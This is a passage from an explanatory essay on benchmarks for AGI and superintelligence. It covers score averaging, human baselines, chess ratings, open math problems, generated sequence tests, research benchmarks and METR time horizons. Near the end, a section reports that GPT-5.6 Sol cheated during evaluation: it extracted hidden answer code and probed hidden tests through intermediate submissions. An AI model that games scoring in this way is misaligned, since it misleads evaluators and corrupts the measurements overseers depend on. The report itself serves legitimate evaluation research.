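| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| *Total* | *27* | *57* |

Much stronger models have since replaced both systems, but these results still show what the profile adds to the total score. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, because it could not retain what it learned from one conversation to the next. A general benchmark score would not have shown this weakness, since few benchmarks require a system to remember anything from earlier conversations.

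The table also shows why the score cannot measure superintelligence. Each ability earns no further points beyond the standard of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 had ten points for mathematics in 2025, and a system that proves famous conjectures would also have ten. An AGI and an ASI would both score 100, so the test could be used to confirm that a system had reached AGI, but not to measure how far it was from ASI.

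The list of adult abilities is sensible, but abilities that occur together in people may not occur together in a model. For example, a language model with a very large vocabulary may be unable to store a new word permanently.

### The objection to averaging

Adding up the points lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90 with no ability to store long-term memories, and so have a kind of amnesia. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) criticises the total for this reason and argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, because the areas depend on one another.

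His alternative uses a family of averages. If $x_1$ to $x_{10}$ are the ten scores as fractions of full marks, the average with exponent $p$ is

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores pull the result down more strongly. At $p=0$ (taken as a limit) it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, which is zero if any score is zero. Fourati averages the results over the range from $p=-1$, the harmonic mean, to $p=1$. This lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

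The direction of this correction is reasonable, since a person who could not form new memories would struggle in almost any job, however good they were at mathematics. But the size of the correction depends heavily on small differences between scores near zero. The table below gives several averages of GPT-5's ten scores, and what each would be if it had earned a single point out of ten for storing memories.

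| Type of average | $p$ | GPT-5 as tested | With one point for storing memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 57% | 58% |
| Intermediate | 0.5 | 49% | 54% |
| Geometric | 0 | 0% | 49% |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0% | 37% |

One extra point, which a tester could award or withhold because of one borderline task, lifts the geometric mean from 0% to 49%. The ordinary average penalises a missing ability too little, while the stricter averages can turn a small measurement error into a very large change in the score. Fourati's range of exponents reduces both problems but does not remove them, and no experiment has shown which exponent best predicts how useful a system is in practice.

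Google DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework, by Burnell and colleagues, reports its ten faculties separately as a profile, which avoids having to choose how to average them. Its percentiles come from a sample of people, whereas the AGI score relies mostly on task thresholds chosen to represent an educated adult. The percentiles also extend above the median, but how far depends on the number of people tested.

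If a system outperforms everyone in a random sample of 300 adults, the tester can be 95% confident that it is at or above the 99th percentile of that population. If more than 1% of people could beat it, the chance of drawing 300 who couldn't would be below 5%. The same confidence requires about 3,000 adults for the top 0.1% and about 30,000 for the top 0.01%. An ordinary psychological study with a few hundred participants cannot place a system higher than about the top 1%.

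### How testers make a human baseline

Who is in the human sample and what they were asked to do matter more than the sample's size. GPQA, for example, is a set of graduate-level science questions. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) reported that experts in the relevant subject answered 65% of the questions correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered only 34% correctly, although they could use the internet and spent more than half an hour per question on average. A system that scored 50% would be well above the non-experts but well below the experts.

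A human expert baseline can depend on which experts are tested, even when the questions are the same. Diamond, the best-known part of GPQA, has 198 questions. Experts in the original study answered about 81% of them correctly, while experts with doctorates whom OpenAI later recruited scored about 70%. Rein and colleagues had chosen the Diamond questions largely because their own experts answered them correctly, which raises those experts' average. A system that scored 75% would therefore be above one expert baseline and below the other.

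Testers may also combine the efforts of several people, which can greatly raise the human score. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, requires that at least two of ten people complete a game. If each person had a 40% chance of completing any given game, about 95% of the games would pass. The foundation could then truthfully say that people can solve 100% of the games that passed, although each person would complete only about 40% of them.

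Some human baselines come only from top performers. Mantell and Stewart report results on Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which players build a deck of cards. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, it won 17% and GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. The models may still be better than typical players, since the hardest setting is meant for people who have mastered the others, but placing the models on a human scale would require testing typical players too.

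Slay the Spire is nearly ten years old, and the models had been trained on a lot of text about it, so Epoch also tested the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of its runs at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with about 95% for top players. That setting is easier than the original game's hardest, so comparing results on the two games does not exactly measure the effect of prior knowledge. People have prior knowledge too. A fair comparison would match a model trained on strategy guides with players who have read them, or a model new to the game with new players.

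Time, tools and pay also affect people's scores. A programmer who gets ten minutes and no internet access will finish fewer tasks than one who gets a day, a search engine and a bonus for success. A tester who wants to know whether a system can replace workers should give people the conditions they have at work. Giving people and the system the same limited tools makes more sense for comparing their reasoning. The human baselines from these two setups may differ by more than the scores of two successive models, so a claim such as "above human level" is almost meaningless without a description of the people and conditions.

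### Where people run out

Some researchers have proposed a scale based on the whole world population. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate tasks on 18 dimensions, such as attention, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of particular fields. A written guide for each dimension describes what tasks at each level demand, and a language model uses these guides to rate thousands of benchmark questions. A system's ability on a dimension is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, and its abilities on all the dimensions form its profile. These profiles predicted which new questions a system would answer correctly more accurately than methods that used only the wording of the questions, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks.

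A task is at level $L$ if about one person in $B^L$ can do it, where $B$ is the base of the scale. With $B=10$ and a world population of about 8.3 billion, the levels work out as follows.

| Level | Share of people who can do the task | Number of people in the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 830 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 million |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 83,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 10 million | 830 |
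| 9 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | fewer than one |

The highest level with a human example is the one where only one person is left:

$$L_{\max}=\log_B N=\log_{10}(8.3\times10^9)\approx 9.9$$

The world's population extends the scale to just below level 10. Including everyone who has ever lived, about 117 billion people by a common estimate, would extend it only to level 11.1. The choice of base $B$ matters more. With $B=2$, the current population would extend the scale to about level 33, and with $B=100$, no one in the world would be expected to reach level 5.

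In practice, measurement stops much earlier. A random sample needs about $3\times10^L$ people to show with 95% confidence that a system has reached level $L$, which is 300,000 people for level 5. Testers can avoid such large samples by inviting people already known to be exceptional, such as the winners of a competition with millions of entrants. That works for mathematics or chess, where talented people tend to enter competitions and results are public. No such competition exists for planning a project over several months, and nobody knows who the best 83,000 people at it are.

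Steps on this scale also don't represent equal gains in ability. If an ability follows a bell curve, a person at level 1 is about 1.3 standard deviations above average, one at level 5 about 4.3 and one at level 9 about 6.0. The first four steps cover 3.0 standard deviations and the next four only 1.7. Two systems at levels 5 and 9 might therefore be closer in ability than two at levels 1 and 5.

The scale could be extended upwards mathematically, so that level 12 would be the ability of the best person in a population of a trillion. But this requires assuming a shape for the curve far beyond the ability of any real person, and no test could show which shape is correct. A small change in the assumed shape would change the ability that level 12 stands for.

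Groups don't extend the scale either. Genewein and colleagues compare a superintelligence with a large organisation of experts, but how common a talent is among individuals doesn't measure what such an organisation can do. A thousand competent engineers, none above level 3, can build an aircraft that none of them could build alone. A system that did the same work alone would exceed what any person can do, but its place on the scale would depend on how rare an imaginary individual with that ability would be.

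## Tests that need no human reference

A scale built on human scores ends with the best human, so comparing systems beyond that point requires tests that work without people. Such tests exist for single subjects, but Genewein and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to design a finite, practical benchmark of *general* superhuman intelligence. In the superhuman range, there are no human solutions to compare a system's work with, and people can't judge the work, or can't do so quickly enough. An automatic grader can replace human judges, but a capable system may exploit the grader's faults.

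Genewein and colleagues suggest two approaches. One is to automate the creation of benchmarks, for example by making systems compete, having them compress large amounts of data, or letting one system set problems for another. The other is to measure progress towards an open-ended goal, such as scientific discovery, that a system could hardly advance without general intelligence. But nobody knows how to choose a manageable set of automatic tests that together measure general ability, and systems pursuing open-ended goals produce results so rarely that measurement is slow and noisy.

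### Contests

In a contest the opponent sets the difficulty, so the test gets harder as the competitors improve. Chess uses a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score per game is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. This is the curve from item response theory again, with the opponent's rating in place of a question's difficulty. A player who is 100 points ahead has an expected score of $1/(1+10^{-0.25})$, or 64 points from 100 games. After each game, a player's rating changes by $K(S-E)$, where $S$ is the actual score and $K$ is 10 for top players. The 100-point favourite therefore gains 3.6 points for a win, and loses 1.4 for a draw and 6.4 for a defeat.

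Ratings can compare players who have never played each other. If A is rated 400 points above B, and B 400 above C, the rating formula predicts that A would score 99% against C. Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882 is the highest official rating any human has reached, while the best chess engines are rated around 3,600 on engine lists. With a gap of 700 points, Carlsen at his peak would be expected to score fewer than two points in 100 games. The exact gap is uncertain because the engines on these lists play each other, not people.

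Draws limit how far apart two strong engines can be. The table shows the rating gap if the weaker engine never wins a game.

| Share of games drawn | Stronger engine's score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |
| 98% | 51% | 7 |
| 100% | 50% | 0 |

If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, engines that approach it will have nearly equal ratings even if one calculates much further ahead, and chess will saturate like any other benchmark. It is still easier to tell which engine is stronger than the small rating gaps suggest. If two engines are equal, one of them will win all of the first six decisive games only about 3% of the time, and an engine that wins 2% of its games and loses none needs about 300 games to win six. Tournament organisers can also start games from positions that favour one side and let each engine play both sides.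 If the stronger engine wins with the advantage and draws without it, the rating gap returns to 191 points.

A single rating can also hide weaknesses. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, cite researchers who beat superhuman Go programs with simple strategies designed against them. A rating predicts results against the usual opponents, and none of those opponents had tried these strategies. Contests rank systems well within one game, but they show how a system compares with people only if people play too. A program that plays only Go is not ASI, however high its rating, and Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude AlphaGo for this reason.

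### Unsolved problems

Mathematics has problems that no human has solved, and a solution is often much easier to check than to find. Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

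Readers rarely know how many problems a system tried. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that announced solutions are generally "a numerator without a denominator", because developers publish successes and not failures. One of their examples is OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, which presents ten results by an early version of GPT-6 Astra. The ten solutions cost only about $2,000 in computing, but to judge the model, a reader would also need to know how many other problems it had failed to solve.

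The 9% depends on which 4,000 problems OpenAI chose, so even that figure doesn't measure a level of ability. A list with more obscure questions might have given 30%. Another company also can't simply run its own model on the same list and compare the results, because the problems are no longer unsolved for a model that has read the manuscripts.

Epoch AI's set of 50 open problems has the same limitation. A computer program can check the answer to each problem. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly, but mathematicians had searched for such a grid for decades. In August 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution by three people and Claude.

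Epoch AI removes a problem from the test once someone solves it, because a later solution would not be a discovery. Its *About FrontierMath* gives this removal as the reason for publishing no percentage scores for individual systems. If one model solves three of 50 problems in March and another solves two of the remaining 47 in June, the second may well be stronger, since the first had the chance to solve the easiest problems.

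Nobody knows in advance how hard an open problem is. Item response theory estimates difficulty from who succeeds, so it can't rank problems that everyone has failed to solve. Epoch sorts its problems into four tiers, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough", by how much mathematicians would care about a solution rather than by difficulty. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the first problem in the set solved by AI was a conjecture that two mathematicians had published in 2019 and then failed to prove in several attempts. Epoch later dropped it as not notable enough. Epoch also estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could accept, so even a perfect system would leave some unsolved. Daniel Litt, one of the editors, concludes in the editors' commentary for Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that "we'll never know when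 the benchmark is saturated".

It can even be unclear whether AI solved a problem. The change log of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page for open problems records an August solution whose authors said they could not separate their own reasoning from the AI's. Epoch first credited the solution to humans, then in September introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases.

A fairer comparison gives every system the same problems at the same time, as Adamczewski and Bloom did with their 68 conjectures. GPT-6 Astra's lead of two solutions to none is weak evidence, since two equal systems would produce such a result half the time. Repeated attempts by Astra were more revealing. It solved one of the two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four. With larger budgets it solved three more, each in only some attempts, and it failed all 172 attempts at 56 of the rest. Most of the problems were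 therefore either easy or too hard for Astra, and only three were in the middle range, where a test is most informative.

Results also depend on the budget. During the main run, Astra disproved a conjecture that Erdős posed in 1931, but the result did not count because Astra spent $405 on it and the limit was $300. For future models, Adamczewski and Bloom suggest leaving out every conjecture that someone solved before a model's training ended and comparing all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair, but the set shrinks as more conjectures are solved.

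First Proof (2026) avoids unsolvable problems by using research questions that people have already solved in at most 12 pages. In October 2026, five systems had 24 hours to answer ten of them, and thirty experts graded the results. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, a scaffold built on Astra solved nine, and a system based on the open model Kimi K3 solved none. These scores are good evidence that Astra is more capable than the Kimi system, but not that the scaffold is more capable than Astra alone. The scaffold also cost $1,888 to run, against $36 for Astra. Because people must solve the problems first and then grade the answers, this design cannot test for abilities beyond those of human mathematicians.

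### Generated tasks of known difficulty

A computer can generate any number of hard problems, for instance by multiplying two large prime numbers and giving a system the product to factor. But a system could excel at factoring and at nothing else. Several researchers have turned to Kolmogorov complexity, which Legg and Hutter used to weight their environments, for a more general source of problems.

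SuperARC, which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues published in 2026 as a test for superintelligence, uses sequences of increasing complexity, most of them strings of zeros and ones. A system that has understood the pattern in a long sequence should be able to write a program much shorter than the sequence. The main finding was that language models mostly returned a program that just prints the sequence.

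Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, finds this result unsurprising and the test too narrow. SuperARC has a fixed list of sequences, and it does not exclude those with more than one reasonable continuation. It also treats cultural knowledge as contamination, whereas he wants a test to include it. He has a stake in the debate, because he helped design a similar test, the C-test, in 1998 and now proposes a successor. But his point about continuations is sound. After *a, b, b, c, c*, the rule "the *n*th letter *n* times" gives *c*, and the rule "one *a*, then every letter twice" gives *d*, so a system that answers *d* has not shown a lack of intelligence. For short strings, printing the string can also be the right answer, since a program with a loop may be longer than the string.

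His new test, C-test ONE, measures difficulty with a quantity introduced by the computer scientist Leonid Levin:

$$Kt(x)=\min_{p}\{\ell(p)+\log_2\tau(p)\}$$

Here $p$ is any program that produces $x$, $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits and $\tau(p)$ is the number of steps it takes. A systematic search through all programs finds $p$ after at most about $2^{\ell(p)}\,\tau(p)$ steps, and $Kt$ is the logarithm of that number. Each extra bit therefore doubles the length of the search. Counting the steps makes $Kt$ computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity.

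In C-test ONE, the programs are English phrases that a language model runs. A phrase's length is $-\log_2$ of the probability the model gives it after seeing the start of the sequence, so less expected phrases count as longer. If a phrase has a probability of 1/1,024 and the model then needs 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) to work out the answer, the difficulty is $10 + \log_2 4{,}096 = 22$ bits.

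1. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and cheap model, invents a rule, such as "the first letter of each chemical element's symbol". It applies the rule several times, and the test keeps the sequence (H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N and so on) if the results agree.
2. The same model looks for rival rules that fit the visible letters but continue differently, such as repeating the first six letters forever. The test shows more letters until no rival is about as simple as the intended rule.
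3. A small open model, Qwen3-14B, receives the visible letters and a hint, such as "chemical elements". If it can continue the sequence, the best hint found determines the difficulty.
4. The system under test sees the visible letters without a hint and has to give the next five.

Weak models can set problems for much stronger ones this way because they start from the rule and never have to discover it. Of 151 candidate problems, 51 passed every check. The twelve tested models failed harder problems more often, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and success. The models' abilities also correlated at 0.76 with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, though only ten models had both measures. The hardest problem had a difficulty of 380 bits, while the fitted success rate of the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell below one third at 190 bits. The difficulty range therefore extends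 beyond what today's models can reliably solve, but Hernández-Orallo concedes that few of the problems are that hard.

The scale is less reliable than its unit suggests. The table shows the difficulty at which each model's fitted success rate is 50%, calculated from the published curves for two reference models.

| Model under test | Ability with Qwen3-14B as reference | Ability with Phi-4 as reference |
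|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 bits | 152 bits |
| Claude Opus 5 | 151 bits | 153 bits |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 141 bits | 152 bits |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 bits | 78 bits |

GPT-5.6 Sol is nine bits ahead of Opus 5 when Qwen3-14B is the reference, which corresponds to about 500 times as much search, but the lead disappears when Phi-4 is the reference. Legg and Hutter's measure depends on its reference machine in the same way. Haiku scores far below the other three models with both references, so the test separates models that differ greatly.

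Difficulty is also only an upper limit, because an item rated at 350 bits may have a much shorter description that neither Gemini nor Qwen found. A superhuman system might find a simpler rule than the intended one, continue the sequence accordingly and lose the point. This problem would get worse as the gap between the examiner and the system grew, and the test is meant to be most useful when that gap is large. C-test ONE can rank systems at finding patterns in sequences. Its scale has a true zero but does not show where humans fall on it, and Hernández-Orallo leaves games and other kinds of task to later versions.

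Compression, another of Genewein and colleagues' candidate tests, needs no intended rule. A system predicts each next symbol in a body of data, and a symbol to which it gave probability $p$ adds $-\log_2 p$ bits to its total, so better predictions mean a smaller total. A tester can compare two systems on the same new data without a human score or answer key. But the smallest possible total is the data's Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot be computed, so the tester would not know how much room for improvement was left.

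### Research projects

Research projects are closer to open-ended goals than puzzles are. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests systems on 60 projects from 11 fields, including chemistry, astronomy and robotics. Each project comes in four versions that share the same data, required results and scoring.

- B1 describes the full method, step by step.
- B2 gives only the general method.
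- B3 gives only the goal and the data.
- B4 is B3 with irrelevant information added.

In one project, a system must predict how a physical quantity will spread over a surface. B1 supplies the governing equation and a procedure for solving it, and B2 gives the equation's type and suitable numerical methods. In B3, the system must work out the equation from the observations. The table shows scores out of 100 for some of the 18 combinations of model and scaffold that Zhou and colleagues tested.

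| System | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest reasoning effort | 71.8 | 49.6 | 51.6 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, second-highest effort | 62.8 | 43.0 | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 (one run only) | 72.3 | 45.8 | 40.7 | 42.4 |
| Kimi K3 in Claude Code | 55.8 | 35.2 | 27.8 | 29.6 |
| Average of all 18 | 50.9 | 29.1 | 26.6 | 27.0 |

Removing the detailed procedure lowers scores by an average of 22 points, but removing the name of the method as well lowers them by only another 2.5. Zhou and colleagues conclude that systems struggle mainly with turning a method into a working procedure. Alternatively, the systems may usually be able to guess the method from the data, so naming it helps little.

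The benchmark separates some systems clearly. The 11-point gap on B3 between the two settings of GPT-5.6 Sol is more than four standard errors, judging by the variation between three runs. But rankings depend on the amount of guidance. Opus 5 is almost ten points ahead of Sol's second-highest setting on B1 and level with it on B3. Rankings also depend on the scaffold, since MiMo V2.5 Pro's overall score rose from 16 to 23 when it used Claude Code instead of its own company's software.

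Despite its name, ASI-Bench does not test for superintelligence. People prepared and checked a reference solution for every project, so a score of 100 would mean that a system had met standards that human experts set and could reach. The results include no human scores, so they don't show how an individual scientist or a research team would compare. The benchmark is broader than tests based on chess or number sequences, but it includes only research that a computer can carry out and score. Building it took 31,000 hours of human work, or more than 500 hours per project. At that rate, people could hardly write new projects fast enough to keep up with systems that improve every few months, which is a good argument for automating the work.

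### Contradictions

A system's answers can contradict each other even when nobody knows the right answer. If a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of these forecasts is wrong. Fluri and colleagues test for such contradictions by asking a system questions whose true answers must satisfy some logical relation, then checking whether the system's answers satisfy it.

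They applied it to Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any human. Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Turning a board without pawns by 90 degrees changes nothing about the game, as long as castling is impossible, so the rating should stay the same. If the true value is $v$ and Leela gives the two boards $v_1$ and $v_2$, then

$$|v_1-v|+|v_2-v|\ \ge\ |v_1-v_2|$$

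At least one rating must therefore be wrong by half the difference or more, whatever $v$ is.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Ratings differ by over 0.1 | By over 0.25 | By over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
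| Swap White and Black | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then put the chance at 0% once Black played it. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times more than random sampling. Language models from 2023 made more obvious errors. GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, was sometimes more willing to grant a defendant bail after the researchers added crimes to the defendant's record.

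Finding no contradictions proves much less. An engine that rated every position 0 would pass all four chess tests and be useless. Fluri and colleagues did find that Leela's evaluations contradicted each other less often when it searched more deeply, but eight times as much search reduced failures only by a factor of three to seven. The number of contradictions is therefore an unreliable way to rank different systems, and it does not measure their level of capability. It does set a minimum for a system's errors in any field where the answers have to be consistent, even if the system is better than everyone who might check it.

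### From one domain to general ability

Suppose one system beats another at chess, proves more conjectures and solves harder sequences, and both are far better than any human at all three. The tests have separated two superhuman systems, but neither is necessarily an ASI, which would have to outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything. The best system can differ even between neighbouring fields, as Lee found for mathematics and software engineering.

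More tests would help if they were a fair sample of human work. If a system proved superhuman in all of 20 randomly chosen domains, the tester could be 95% confident that it was superhuman in at least 86% of all domains. Raising the 86% to 99% at the same confidence would take about 300 domains, the same as the number of people needed to place a system in the top 1%. But no one has a complete list of domains to draw from, and those that can be tested without human scores are far from a random sample.

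Tests that need no human reference suit domains where answers are easy to check. Hernández-Orallo attributes the recent progress of reasoning models in mathematics and programming to this property, because developers can train a model on any task that a computer can grade. Superhuman ability is therefore likely to be easiest to measure where AI is strongest. Epoch AI acknowledges a similar bias within mathematics. Its open problems ask for concrete objects, which may suit AI especially well, and two of the three editors warn that a system could solve the entire set without being superhuman at mathematical research as a whole.

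Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, argues that a finite set of tests could still be enough. He treats sets of tests as points in a space, with similar sets close together. If a system's score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, its scores on a tested point and an untested point at distance $d$ differ by at most $L\,d$. Tested points spread evenly through a region would then determine performance everywhere in it to within a known margin. With $L=1$ and every point within 0.05 of a tested one, each untested score would be within five percentage points of a known score.

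The mathematics is simple and correct, but it relies on an assumption that is in doubt. Current systems are so uneven that $L$ may be very large, and nobody has measured these distances for real benchmarks. A proof-checking program also cannot test whether a system can negotiate a peace treaty or run a hospital well for ten years, and an ASI would have to do both better than any team of people.

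## Trials on long tasks and real work

Proofs, puzzles and chess games end with a result that a computer can check. Most paid work is messier, and much of it takes days, with each step depending on earlier ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from the research nonprofit METR, introduced the time horizon to measure how well AI handles longer tasks. METR usually reports it as the length of task, in human working time, at which a system succeeds half the time.

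METR can put models released years apart on the same chart because its unit is human time. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that there is no obvious way to do this with percentages from different benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts such percentages on one scale statistically, but its points have no meaning outside the index, whereas most people have some idea what a programmer can do in an afternoon.

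### From human timings to a time horizon

The procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has four main steps.

1. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, attempt a task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI.
2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If three people finish in one, two and four hours and a fourth fails, the length is $\sqrt[3]{1\times2\times4}=2$ hours. The failed attempt doesn't count.
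3. The model attempts the task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. After doing this for every task, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the equation of the curve as

$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

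where $p$ is the probability of success and $t$ is the length of the task. This is the item response curve again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. A higher $\alpha$ means a more capable model, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Take an invented model with $\alpha=4.2$ and $\beta=0.6$, and measure $t$ in minutes.

| Length of task | Predicted success |
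|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 92% |
| 32 minutes | 77% |
| 128 minutes | 50% |
| 8.5 hours | 23% |
| 34 hours | 8% |

The model's 50% time horizon is 128 minutes, but its 80% time horizon is only 26 minutes. A user who needs reliable results can therefore trust it only with tasks much shorter than 128 minutes.

AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

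METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are new to a project. METR compares these testers to new hires or freelancers, who need longer than an employee who already knows the code. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### When a model solves the longest tasks

The margins of error in the table are wide. The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which enlarged the set of tasks in January 2026. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

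| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |

The measure easily separates GPT-4 from o3. Among the later models, each interval overlaps with the next, but the overlap overstates the uncertainty about their order. METR's intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Models that attempted the same tasks share much of that uncertainty, so their ranking is more certain than their individual horizons.

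Opus 4.6 has a much wider interval because it had nearly saturated the test. Cotra counts 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that are too hard for it, and few such tasks were left.

The estimate can quickly become unreliable. Suppose another invented model solves 15 of 20 four-hour tasks, and the longest tasks in the test are 20 that take 16 hours each. The table gives the task length at which a curve drawn through the model's success rates at those two lengths crosses 50%.

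| 16-hour tasks solved | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 16 hours |
| 11 of 20 | 22 hours |
| 12 of 20 | 36 hours |
| 13 of 20 | 96 hours |
| 14 of 20 | about 1,700 hours |

Solving four more tasks multiplies the estimate by more than a hundred. The model has barely changed, but the curve has become so flat that it crosses 50% at a task length far beyond any in the test. Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

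Statisticians can make the estimate more stable by assuming that every model's success rate falls equally fast as tasks get longer, so that only $\alpha$ differs between models. Nguyen and Fithian found that this version predicted held-out results better than METR's original on 11 of 12 criteria. However, the estimate still depends on the assumption that success on tasks longer than 16 hours follows the same pattern as on shorter ones.

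### What a human hour measures

Human timings are scarcest for the longest tasks. Of METR's 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of these and relies on estimates for the other 26. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the whole set lacks valid timings.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to see how much the human times affect them. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times made the confidence intervals 14% wider. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

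The rate of progress was much more stable. The *doubling time*, which is how long the longest horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times are 50% too long, all the horizons are too, and neither the order of the models nor the doubling time changes. Time horizons are therefore more useful for ranking models than for placing them on a human scale. ErnestScribbler mentions that METR may have given the harder tasks to more capable people, which would make those tasks look too short and could affect the trend as well.

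Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Even with perfect timings, equal jumps in the horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI and found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether difficulty also levels off around 50 or 500 hours.

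Cotra doubts that the concept of a time horizon still works at those lengths. An hour-long bug fix is hard to divide among several programmers, but a month-long project usually splits into smaller pieces, and a years-long one almost always does. METR already excludes the obvious cases by counting, for example, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but most long software projects may be partly like that too. If so, a system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size by dividing them up. Its horizon would then jump from weeks to years without much change in ability.

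Cotra expects this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself be a two-month task. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring a task by how long a large team would need. This is closer to Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI, which uses a comparison with groups. But timing teams would be far more expensive than timing individuals.

### Runs that succeed by cheating

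A scoring program can mark an attempt as successful without detecting how the model succeeded. METR (2026) began to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon shortly before the model's public release and found that the result depended heavily on how the testers detected and counted cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

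Suppose a model attempts twenty 16-hour tasks. It solves ten honestly, cheats on four and fails the other six.

| Treatment of the four cheated tasks | Success rate on 16-hour tasks | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|---|
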